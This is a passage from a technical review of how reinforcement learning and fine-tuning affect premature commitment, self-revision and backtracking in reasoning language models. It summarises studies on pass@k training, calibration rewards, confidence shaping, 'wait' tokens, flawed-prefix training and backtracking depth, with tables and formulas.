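|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 10.1% | 10.9% | 21.6% |
| For one attempt | 12.9% | 21.3% | 45.2% | 56.0% |
| For $k$ attempts | 17.9% | 29.8% | 44.5% | 57.4% |
| For $k$ attempts, then for one | 30.8% | 40.6% | 46.8% | 57.9% |

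In the smaller model, training for $k$ attempts improved even pass@1, and a second stage of ordinary training improved it much further. Much of the second-stage gain came from code-breaking puzzles, where pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. The larger model reached 95.8% on those puzzles with ordinary training alone and gained little from training for $k$ attempts. This suggests that the smaller model had been stuck on approaches that the larger one got past with ordinary training. In other tests, training for $k$ attempts also kept entropy higher and made the model's wrong answers more varied. None of these measurements show whether the model became more likely to revise an early choice within a trace.

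### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another remedy makes bluffing costly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence $q$, between 0 and 1, after each answer. They subtracted the Brier score, the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, from the usual reward:

$$R = \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}} - (q - \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}})^2$$

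The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.20 when the model's stated confidence is 100% and 0.36 when it is 60%. In general, for an answer with probability $p$ of being right, a stated confidence of $p$ gives the highest average reward, $p^2$. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model still maximizes its reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

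On HotpotQA, which asks questions that draw on several documents, Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.37 after ordinary RLVR. Training with the new reward instead reduced the error to 0.03, with an accuracy of 62.1% compared with 63.0% for ordinary RLVR. In mathematics, the new reward reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. On other subjects, the models trained on HotpotQA had an error of 0.46 after ordinary RLVR and 0.21 after training with the new reward, compared with 0.40 for the base model.

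A model trained this way can still commit to an answer in its first sentence, because it states its confidence after the answer and can report low confidence then. Damani and colleagues also found that the probability of the answer's tokens poorly predicted whether the answer was right. They attribute this to the model's tendency to commit to an answer during its reasoning, which pushes the probability of the final tokens close to 1.

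Later work adjusts the reward or applies it earlier. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that right and wrong answers earn the same reward when the model states zero confidence, and adds a margin so that right answers always earn more. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) probes unfinished traces and rewards the model for being more confident in those more likely to lead to a solution. This last method comes closest to discouraging premature commitment, since a model would lose reward for being confident after a bad opening.

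### Progressive confidence shaping

Gai and colleagues' own remedy rewards the shape of the confidence trajectory. During training they probe each trace at six points, from 0% to 100%, and record how often the forced answer is correct. They multiply the six values $c$ by a fixed scoring vector and subtract the result from the trace's advantage:

$$\tilde{A} = A - \eta\,\langle c, w\rangle, \qquad w = (0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5)$$

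The angle brackets mean that matching entries are multiplied and then added, and $\eta$ sets the strength. A trace with values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 has a penalty of 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.03 − 0.06 − 0.27 − 0.50 = −0.69. Subtracting a negative penalty makes it a bonus. These are the effects on four invented traces when $\eta$ is 1:

| Trace | Share of correct forced answers at the six points | Change in advantage |
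|---|---|---|
| Works out the right answer | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 | +0.69 |
| Right from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Abandons a right answer | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | −0.60 |
| Wrong from the start and never changes | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a case where the method doesn't serve its purpose. A model that immediately settles on a wrong answer and never reconsiders gets no penalty, because the training probes measure agreement with the correct answer, not the model's own. It is only at a disadvantage relative to traces that earn a bonus. Gai and colleagues chose this version because the existing answer checker can score it and because it gives partial credit to failed traces that come close to the right answer along the way. The method therefore rewards a mix of gradual confidence and progress.

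| Task and model | Measure | Ordinary GRPO | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Countdown, 3B | pass@1 | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Easy Countdown, 3B | pass@1 | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Science questions, 1.7B | Accuracy | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Science questions, 4B | Accuracy | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Science questions, 8B | Accuracy | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Hard math problems, 7B | pass@1 | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| AIME 2025, 1.5B | pass@64 | 36.7% | 43.3% |

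Accuracy improved in every row, but the gain was large only on hard Countdown. On AIME, it was two problems out of 30. The 7B model also became more likely to mention misleading hints that the researchers had added to AIME problems, doing so in 22.2% of traces instead of 15.2%.

To separate the two rewards, Gai and colleagues applied shaping only to traces with correct answers, which removed the partial credit for failed traces. Accuracy on hard Countdown still rose by 24.0 points, more than half of the full 42.0-point gain. This is the best evidence that favoring gradual confidence helps even without partial credit.

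The Countdown gain is also large partly because the baseline was weak. The model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 19.1% of the hard problems with one try and only 24.0% with 128, so it was repeating nearly the same attempt each time. Any method that prevented this repetition might have produced part of the gain. The baseline is about 30% in the paper's appendix, which would reduce the gain to about 31 points.

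On hard Countdown, $\eta$ was 0.01, so shaping could change an advantage by at most 0.009, while ordinary advantages are often around 1. Shaping may have mainly influenced groups where every trace failed or every trace succeeded, because the bonus, though tiny, is the only signal there.

The reasoning itself also improved. Among hard Countdown traces that reached a right answer, the share with at least one flaw fell from 23.5% to 9.2%. Among all hard Countdown traces, it fell from 93.5% to 45.5%, but most of that drop reflects higher accuracy, because the checker automatically counts a wrong final equation as a flaw.

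Early confidence also has sources other than reinforcement learning. In Qwen3 base models, before any such training, Gai and colleagues found that prematurely confident traces on chemistry questions became more common as model size increased from 1.7 billion to 4 billion to 8 billion parameters. Larger models probably know more of the answers before they start writing, which would justify some of this confidence. The trend was the same when the researchers counted only correct answers, which is consistent with this explanation.

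## Does reinforcement learning make models revise more or less?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own text, including its mistakes, so it removes the mismatch behind exposure bias. It also encourages the model to notice contradictions and start again, if this leads to more right answers. On this argument, RLVR should reduce premature commitment.

DAgger also trains a learner in situations that its own actions produce, but an expert supplies the correction. In RLVR, the model has to write the correction itself before training can reinforce it. A rare correction may never appear in a short run but will appear many times in a long one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 512 traces at each of 10,400 steps. A correction that appeared in one trace in 1,000 would have appeared about 5,300 times in that run.

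### When does checking earn a reward?

Checking can also do harm, because a model may talk itself out of a right answer. Suppose the first answer is right with probability $a$. A check turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability $r$, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability $h$. Checking then changes accuracy by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

With $r = 0.2$ and $h = 0.05$, the effect depends on how good the first answers are:

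| First answers that are right | Change in accuracy from checking |
|---|---|
| 30% | +12.5 points |
| 50% | +7.5 points |
| 80% | 0 |
| 95% | −3.8 points |

An outcome reward therefore encourages checking on problems the model often gets wrong and discourages it on problems the model usually gets right. Because training raises $a$, a single run can reward checking at first and penalize it later, unless the checks also become more reliable.

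### Reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of reflection growing during training. DeepSeek trained it from a base model without demonstrations of reasoning, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Meanwhile, the count of ten reflective words, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold. The word "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

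Some of this growth may reflect longer responses, which have room for more words of every kind. DeepSeek also doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens at about step 8,200, close to the spike in "wait". A higher limit lets more traces that include a recheck finish and receive a reward.

Reflective words also don't guarantee a new approach. In the paper's "aha moment", a partly trained version writes "Wait, wait. Wait." while solving an equation with nested square roots, then starts again by squaring both sides, as it did the first time.

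Other runs show both increases and decreases in revision. *SRPO* (2025) also reports that reflection and backtracking became more frequent during training. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) counted the words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate". They became more common when the model trained on a single problem, and slightly less common when it trained on about 1,200. In both cases, the count rose and fell with response length.

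### Why one model improved and another stalled

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two base models of similar size given the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%. Before training, Qwen checked its results and backtracked much more often than Llama.

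To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Llama before reinforcement learning on Countdown traces that another model had been prompted to write with particular behaviors. When the traces included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen under the same reinforcement learning, even if every solution in the traces was wrong. Traces that were empty or padded to the same length with placeholder tokens left its accuracy at 30–35%. Llama therefore needed examples of backtracking, and neither correct answers nor extra length could replace them.

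The experiment shows that backtracking is enough to start the improvement, but not that it is necessary, because every set of traces with real reasoning included it. Countdown also suits backtracking unusually well. Unlike a wrong step in a proof or a forecast, an expression that misses the target is immediately detectable, so the model's checks rarely do harm.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviors that already occur in successful traces. They also found that these behaviors are rare in ordinary mathematical web text. When they further pretrained Llama on documents rich in these behaviors, it again caught up with Qwen.

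### Where the habit comes from

DeepSeek-R1-Zero probably also inherited its habit of self-reflection from its base model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested that base model on 500 math problems and found a fair amount of self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. Self-reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero but did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou et al., 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. It examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning on base models that hardly used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 cases "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. Other openings such as "hmm" and "let me check" did not take its place. In OLMo-3, whose developers released its intermediate versions, the word appeared during a late stage of pretraining that included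 reasoning traces.

Once a model uses the word, reinforcement learning can multiply it or remove it:

| Starting model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after | MATH-500 accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | under 0.01 → 0 | 16.9% → 76.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 5.07 → 12.68 | 52.3% → 84.9% |
| MiMo-7B | 4.95 → 6.62 | 65.8% → 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fine-tuned to write "Wait" | 7.52 → 0 | 41.0% → 77.6% |

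The training recipe matters too. When Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base model with their own version of GRPO, the rate of "wait" fell slightly instead of rising. The result in the last row of the table is simpler to explain, because the fine-tuning data consisted of correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait". The word therefore had little to do with fixing errors, and the model could drop it without performing worse.

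A model can also revise without words such as "wait". Late in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and tried one expression after another until one worked. The absence of "wait" in 17 runs is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning rarely introduces the word, but weaker evidence that those models never revise.

Work on internal activations suggests that base models have part of the mechanism for backtracking but don't use it. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with the R1-Distill model built from it. They found a pattern in the base model's activations that tends to appear before backtracking in the reasoning traces it reads. Adding this pattern to the distilled model's activations made it backtrack more, but adding it to the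 base model's did not. Fine-tuning apparently connected an existing signal to a new behavior. The study covers only one fine-tuned model, which was trained on another model's traces rather than by reinforcement learning.

### How often does a written revision change the answer?

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first stating a candidate answer. They used a language model to find every later candidate in 3,427 math traces per model. Over 90% of the passages between one candidate and the next did not change the answer, and usually under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first candidate made up 17–48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 points.

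These rates are low partly because a correct first answer needs no revision. They also exclude revisions made before the first written answer, where Scalena and colleagues found most of them. *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly found that a "wait" before the jump in the answer's probability often introduces an alternative, while one after it mostly introduces a double-check. Kang and colleagues found the pattern in all eight of their models, four trained by reinforcement learning and four on other models' traces, so it is not peculiar to reinforcement learning.

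d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, followed revision through training itself. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO and had GPT-4o look for changes of strategy in over a million traces. Such changes occurred in about 6% of traces and did not become more frequent as training went on. On MATH-500, the smallest model was right in 14% of the traces with a change and 33% of those without. Much of that gap reflects difficulty, because it shrank from 18 points to about 8 when the researchers compared traces on the same problems. The training was also mild. It raised this model's accuracy only from 31% to 35%, so the result says little about runs as long as DeepSeek's.

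They then asked the model to reconsider every answer, with a prompt beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of 320,000 pairs of answers, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Reconsidering therefore corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and changed about 23% of the right ones to wrong. Accuracy rose only because the model had started with more wrong answers than right ones. By the formula above, the same rates would leave accuracy unchanged for a model that was right half the time and lower it for a more accurate model.

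Stronger models can also benefit from a prompt to recheck their work. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra material in the prompt made two models check their work less often. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the resulting traces improved the final answers, even on olympiad problems.

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can make revision more genuine comes from Kou and colleagues, who planted arithmetic errors in otherwise correct solutions. The OLMo-3 base model wrote "wait" within two sentences of an error in 47.1% of cases, and the trained model did so in 73.7%. After correct steps, the rate was 19.9% for the base model and only slightly higher, 25.4%, for the trained model. The word became a better signal of an error, but the test did not measure whether the model then fixed the error.

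Measured revision rates also depend on the judge. In a sample of 60 sentences from the same two models, human experts judged that the share of real revisions had risen from 1.3% to 15.9%. With one language model as the judge, the share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, while another language model's judgments roughly matched the experts'. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's judge agreed well with human raters on MATH-500, but measuring a trend over training accurately is harder than assigning a single label correctly.

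### Going back over the same ground

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, returns to earlier ideas. A trace usually opens with one long attempt that reaches an answer, followed by shorter rounds of reconsideration. Some rounds try a new method, some abandon one halfway, and many repeat an earlier check. The paper calls this repetition rumination and finds more of it on harder math problems.

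In one of its examples, R1 has to count the ways eight people can sit around a table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. R1 treats the three as a block and correctly gets 720. It then fixes Pierre's seat, puts Rosa and Thomas on either side of him, and gets 240, which is too low by a factor of three because Pierre doesn't have to sit in the middle. R1 detects the conflict and keeps comparing the two figures. In its twentieth round, it still puts Rosa and Thomas on either side of Pierre, but now gets 480. R1 reconsiders its answer repeatedly, even though its first one was right, but never revises the assumption that Pierre sits in the middle, which causes the conflict.

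An early guess can set off this kind of rechecking. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) had three reasoning models answer each question immediately, 64 times, and compared these guesses with the answer each model reached by reasoning. Reasoning traces were 21–43% longer when the guesses were far from the reasoned answer than when the guesses were close to it. The text before the first written answer was about equally long in both groups, so harder questions don't explain the difference. For example, when asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", R1 tends to guess two, counts three, and then keeps recounting.

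Two interventions support a causal link. In the first, the researchers deleted the question as soon as a 14-billion-parameter model reached an answer, which removed 31–53% of the text that would have followed. Accuracy fell by less than a point on letter counting and rose slightly on harder tasks. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on false statements about the letter counts it would later have to find. Compared with a control, its traces grew from 356 tokens to 455 and its accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.4%. Fine-tuning on true statements shortened the traces and raised accuracy.

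These results count against the simplest version of early fixing, in which the first guess becomes the answer. R1 solved 3.3% of the 2024 AIME problems when it guessed immediately and 76.7% after reasoning, so it usually replaced its guess. But the guess still led the model to recheck sound reasoning, and a wrong guess sometimes became the final answer. Dang and colleagues suggest that RLVR may encourage this repeated checking, though they did not test this.

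### Dropping a good approach too soon

Models can also revise when they should persist. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) uses the term underthinking for when a model abandons a promising line of reasoning too early. In the models it studied, wrong responses were 225% longer than right ones and contained 418% more switches between lines of thought. Length accounts for much of that difference, but wrong responses still had about 1.6 times as many switches per token. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found that hasty switching becomes more frequent on harder problems.

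Both results are correlations. A model with no workable idea will try many and still fail, so the switching may result from difficulty rather than cause errors. Still, underthinking shows why the number of revisions is a poor measure of judgment, since a model fails to respond to what its reasoning has shown whether it abandons a sound method or keeps a faulty assumption.

### More revision, fewer approaches

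Reinforcement learning may make a model revise more within each trace while also making its traces more alike. It would do this by strengthening a whole sequence of first attempt, doubt and second attempt that usually earns the reward.

Gandhi and colleagues' primed Llama comes closest to showing both effects in one run. Reinforcement learning increased its backtracking and checking, while its use of subgoals and working backward from the target declined. The match is loose because these are general habits rather than approaches to a particular problem. The OLMo-3 results fit the first half of the account, and the losses in pass@k at large $k$ fit the second.

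In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning. The range of problems it could solve grew at first, then a long phase of training refined its performance within that range. The model began to check its own work and explore parallel solutions without demonstrations. However, the first stage of training gave more weight to longer correct responses, which favors any habit that adds text.

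Reinforcement learning does not always make models revise more. Most of the runs that Kou and colleagues examined gained accuracy with no visible increase in revision, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also saw no increase during training. On Countdown, where Gandhi and colleagues saw backtracking grow, a Qwen model of the same size stopped writing out its reasoning altogether in some other runs. An increase seems to require a base model that already revises, problems on which revising helps, and enough tokens to finish. None of these experiments measured both revision within traces and variety of approach across traces in the same model, so the link between the two is inferred from separate studies.

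## Can models be trained to back up, and does it help?

Reinforcement learning usually strengthens backtracking only in models that already do some of it. Researchers have therefore tried to teach it directly, by training models on example traces that abandon a wrong step or by having them practice from partial solutions that already contain a mistake.

A small number puzzle shows what an example trace looks like. The task is to make 36 from 4, 7 and 8, using each number once:

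> 7 + 8 = 15. That leaves 15 and 4, which cannot make 36. Go back to 4, 7 and 8. 4 × 7 = 28. 28 + 8 = 36.

The first step is correct arithmetic but a dead end, because no arithmetic operation on 15 and 4 gives 36. A model should learn from this trace to recognize the dead end and leave it, but not to start with 7 + 8. Ordinary next-token training would teach both, because its loss counts every token.

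### Which tokens should carry loss?

Training can avoid this with a loss mask, which gives each token a weight $m_t$ of 1 or 0:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log \pi(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

| Text in the trace | Weight | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 = 15 | 0 | Nothing |
| That leaves 15 and 4, which cannot make 36. Go back to 4, 7 and 8. | 1 | Notice the dead end and leave it |
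| 4 × 7 = 28 | 1 | Take a useful step after backing up |
| 28 + 8 = 36 | 1 | Finish the solution |

Suppose the model gives the wrong step a probability of 0.2 and, once that step is in the trace, gives the retraction a probability of 0.1. Without a mask, the wrong step adds 1.61 to the loss and the retraction adds 2.30. Training then raises both probabilities, so the model becomes more likely to make the error and to retract it. With the wrong step masked, only the retraction's 2.30 counts. The wrong step stays in the context, so the model still learns to retract it.

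### Erasing an error or writing past it

Early methods let the model erase tokens it had already written. In *SequenceMatch* (2023), Cundy and Ermon gave a language model a backspace action that deletes a sampled token. They treated writing as imitation learning, like the driving example, and wanted the model to use backspace whenever a token led to text unlike its training data. The method improved on ordinary next-token training in text generation and arithmetic. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) defines backtracking more broadly, as the ability to stop a line of reasoning before it is complete and return to any earlier point.

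When a model retracts an error in writing, the error stays in the context, where it can still influence the model, as wrong drafts did even when models had judged them wrong. Erasing the error prevents this, but unless something records the attempt, the model is as likely to make the same error as it was before. If it chose 7 + 8 with probability 0.2 the first time, it will choose it with probability 0.2 again. A model that always takes its most probable step would repeat the error indefinitely.

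Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied grade-school math problems and found that a model's internal activations often show that it has made a mistake. Letting the model retry at random was not very efficient. Pretraining on solutions that correct each error immediately worked much better, raising accuracy from 78% to 94% according to their summary. With fake mistakes, which take no effort to generate, accuracy reached 91%.

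### Self-Backtracking

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, combined training on errors with a search program, a method they call Self-Backtracking. Half of their training examples are correct solutions $y$ to a question $x$. The other half contain the beginning of a correct solution, one wrong step $e$ and a special token that means "back up". For one example of each kind, the loss is

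$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) - \big[\log p(\text{start} \mid x) + \log p(\text{back} \mid x, \text{start}, e)\big]$$

The term before the bracket trains the model to solve the problem, and the bracketed terms train it to begin correctly and to write the backtrack token after an error. The probability of $e$ is not included, so the error adds nothing to the loss. In the puzzle above, the error comes first, so the example would contain only the question, "7 + 8 = 15" and the backtrack token. The example ends there because a program does the backing up.

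To solve a new problem, the program samples $N$ continuations from the model and keeps those without the backtrack token as candidates. It takes $\sqrt{N}$ of the others, deletes the last step of each and samples again from there. After $b$ rounds, it returns the candidate whose tokens have the highest average probability under the model.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on Countdown puzzles with four numbers each, using 500,000 training examples. The wrong steps included dead ends, false arithmetic and numbers that were not in the puzzle. The table shows accuracy on new puzzles whose targets had appeared in training.

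| Training examples | How the model answers | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | Most probable tokens | 28.6% | 34.0% |
| With backtracking | Most probable tokens | 28.9% | 27.6% |
| With backtracking | 32 samples, no backing up | 70.7% | 60.2% |
| With backtracking | 32 samples, one round of backing up | 73.5% | 64.1% |

The full method gained 45 points over ordinary fine-tuning in the smaller model, but very little of that came from backing up. Training on the backtracking examples alone had almost no effect, and lowered the larger model's accuracy. Most of the gain appeared when the program drew 32 samples and chose among them. A round of backing up added only 2.9 points in the smaller model and 3.9 in the larger. Further rounds added little, because the new attempts became too similar.

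Yang and colleagues suggest that the model uses the token to judge its own steps, which would explain why the token helps even when the program never backs up. The experiment doesn't show how accurate those judgments are, because it didn't apply the same sampling and selection to a model trained only on correct solutions. The smaller model reached 41.3% when a separate reward model chose among eight samples, but only 25.6% when the choice was among 32.

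The search also produced useful training data. The researchers fine-tuned the model on correct solutions found by the search, then had it make a single attempt at each problem, always choosing the most probable token. Its accuracy came close to that of the full search after one round of fine-tuning and passed it after three. By then the model had learned to avoid many of the errors, so it had less need to back up.

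### Why imitating corrections can fail

Fine-tuning on corrections does not always teach a model to correct itself. Ye and colleagues found no significant gain from adding corrections during fine-tuning and concluded that the pretraining data must include mistakes. But Tsui's fine-tuning on 5,306 correction traces removed most of the blind spot in Llama-3.1-8B. The starting models may explain the difference. Llama had been pretrained on a great deal of ordinary text in which people change their minds, and the word "Wait" was enough to bring out its ability to correct errors. A model pretrained only on flawless solutions would lack that ability.

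Kumar and colleagues described two other problems in 2024, when they introduced SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method for self-correction. Correction examples often come from another model or an earlier version of the same one, so they may fix mistakes that the model being trained seldom makes. The model may also learn a trivial form of correction, in which it gives its best answer first and then repeats it almost unchanged.

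SCoRe trains a model on two successive attempts of its own. The early stage keeps the first attempt close to what the model would normally write, so the improvement has to come in the second. A later stage adds a bonus when the second attempt is better than the first. Without these measures, a model that answers correctly and then repeats itself gets the same reward as one that finds and fixes an error.

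### Practice from a flawed opening

Newer methods put the beginning of a wrong solution into the trace, leave the model to continue and correct it, and reward a correct final answer. They change only where the model starts, unlike progressive confidence shaping, which changes the reward.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, developed this for problems a model has nearly mastered. If a model solves a problem 97% of the time, about 60% of groups of 16 traces contain no failure, so they provide no learning signal. Starting from an opening that reduces success to 50% makes almost every group useful. It also puts the model in situations it would seldom reach in ordinary training.

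The researchers selected 2,147 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each problem, they took one of the model's wrong traces, cut it at nine points and kept the opening from which its success rate was closest to 50%. Training the model to continue from these openings raised its average accuracy on five math benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems from the beginning raised it to only 40.7%. Training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty raised it to 44.0%, so the flawed openings were about as useful as new problems.

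The model trained on medium-difficulty problems is a good control for recovery because its overall accuracy is nearly the same. Kim and colleagues took 131 problems that every model solved on some attempts but not others, cut each model's own traces at 30% of their length, and sampled new continuations.

| Training | From the question | After the start of a wrong trace | After the start of a correct trace |
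|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Medium-difficulty problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Flawed openings | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

Practice from flawed openings improved recovery by about ten points over the control, and higher general ability can't explain the gain. But the model also made less use of good openings, as happened when Cheng and colleagues taught a model to fall back on a fresh solution. By these figures, the practice raises overall accuracy when more than about 39% of openings come from traces that would end in a wrong answer. On easier problems, where most openings are sound, it could lower accuracy.

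The errors used in training can also come from another model. *DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained two Qwen3 base models on openings from wrong solutions by a much weaker model. One problem asked for the sum of all school enrollments between 150 and 200 that leave a multiple of six when one student is absent. The weak model listed only 193 and 199. The stronger model wrote that it would re-evaluate the problem, then found all nine values and added them up correctly.

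The method adjusts the length of each opening as training proceeds. If $\rho$ is the share of the wrong solution that the model sees, and $a$ the share of its 16 continuations that succeed, the next value is

$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \rho + 0.2\,(a - 0.75)$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.5. If 15 of the 16 succeed, the opening grows by about 4% of the full solution. If only half succeed, it shrinks by 5%. The opening carries no loss. Otherwise, each successful recovery would also make the wrong opening more likely.

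The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.2% accuracy across four math benchmarks and one general reasoning benchmark, compared with 39.6% after ordinary GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 44.9%, compared with 43.0%. Using openings from correct solutions lowered the averages to 36.6% and 39.6%, so the gain depends on the kind of opening.

Xu and colleagues also compared different kinds of bad opening in the smaller model. Errors from an earlier version of the model gave 40.7%, and random tokens gave 40.5%. Random tokens contain no reasoning to correct, yet they produced about a third of the improvement over GRPO, so some of the benefit may come simply from varied or difficult starting points. Responses during training also averaged 1,843 tokens with the flawed openings and 974 without them, so the comparison with GRPO did not hold computation equal.

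### One long search or many short attempts?

A model that backs up uses tokens on steps it later abandons. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, tested whether it is better to use the same computation on several independent attempts. They trained small models from scratch on Countdown and Sudoku. The backtracking model learned from the complete records of a search program that follows one line until it fails and then returns to the last choice, while the direct model learned from only the correct paths in those records.

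At test time, the backtracking model wrote one long trace, and the direct model made many short attempts. The researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt was correct. They compared the models at equal numbers of arithmetic operations, because a long trace takes more computation than its token count suggests. The model computes each new token using all the earlier ones, so part of the computation grows with the square of the length. By their formula, one trace of 4,096 tokens in the 17-million-parameter Countdown model takes as much computation as about 46 solutions of 128 tokens, although it is only 32 times as long as one solution.

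The direct model did better than the backtracking model on Countdown at every level of computation, but worse on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the depth of the search. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three steps, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. The direct model has to get all of them right, but a model that backs up can keep the cells it has already settled.

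They then varied the depth within each game. Joining two Countdown puzzles so that the second required the first's result narrowed the direct model's lead and sometimes reversed it. Starting Sudoku puzzles with ten more cells filled in reduced the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters, though the results were unclear at 17 million. These tests support the explanation better than the original comparison between Countdown and Sudoku, which differ in many ways besides depth.

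The comparison also favors making many attempts because it assumes that a checker can pick out a correct one. This is easy on Countdown, where the arithmetic is simple to verify. When the researchers instead took the direct model's most common answer, accuracy was close to that of a single attempt.

Two weaknesses in the training traces held back the Countdown model, the first being that they prescribed a particular way to search. The backtracking model tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the search program, which solved only 57% of the training puzzles. Enlarging the backtracking model from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not improve it. The direct model, which had never seen the search, solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped the backtracking model, but it still did not outperform the direct model.

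The other weakness was that the traces spelled out every step, including ones the model could have worked out internally. When the researchers left out the last step of each line of search, the model solved 124 of 200 test puzzles, up from 102, and performed about as well as the direct model.

Reinforcement learning changed how the two models compared. After GRPO on the same Countdown puzzles, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles at full length, well above the success rate of the program it had imitated, and its mistakes became less like the program's. The direct model improved greatly on single attempts, to just over 40%, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them helped much less. The backtracking model was less affected by this narrowing, which pass@k measures, because it tries alternatives within one trace.

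### How many backtracks should a training trace contain?

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, directly varied the amount of backtracking in training traces. They wrote traces with a fixed number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last sound step, then fine-tuned models on them and applied reinforcement learning. Besides Countdown and Sudoku, they used Arc-1D, in which the model must infer a rule that changes one row of colored cells into another.

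| Task | Backtracks per trace | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | 0 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 91.5% |
| | 1 | 86.9% | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| | 2 | 86.1% | 89.3% | 87.2% |
| | 3 | 84.8% | 91.4% | 82.6% |
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |
| | 1 | 69.7% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| | 2 | 60.8% | 57.7% | 48.2% |
| | 3 | 32.4% | 31.4% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
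| | 1 | 0.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| | 5 | 28.9% | 32.1% | 25.2% |
| | 10 | 0.0% | 28.0% | 26.9% |

The best number of backtracks was zero for Arc-1D, one for Countdown and five or ten for Sudoku. The Countdown result also held in the newer Qwen3.5-2B, which reached 47.6% with one backtrack and between 29.3% and 35.2% with any other number. The Sudoku figures are less stable. Qwen2.5-3B solved nothing after training on traces with one or ten backtracks but 28.9% after training on traces with five, which looks more like failed training runs than a smooth effect of the number of backtracks.

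Length alone can't explain the Countdown pattern. Traces with one backtrack averaged 796 tokens and traces with three averaged 745, yet Qwen2.5-3B was more than twice as accurate after training on the traces with one. Length may still contribute to the accuracy gap between one backtrack and none, because traces without any averaged only 109 tokens.

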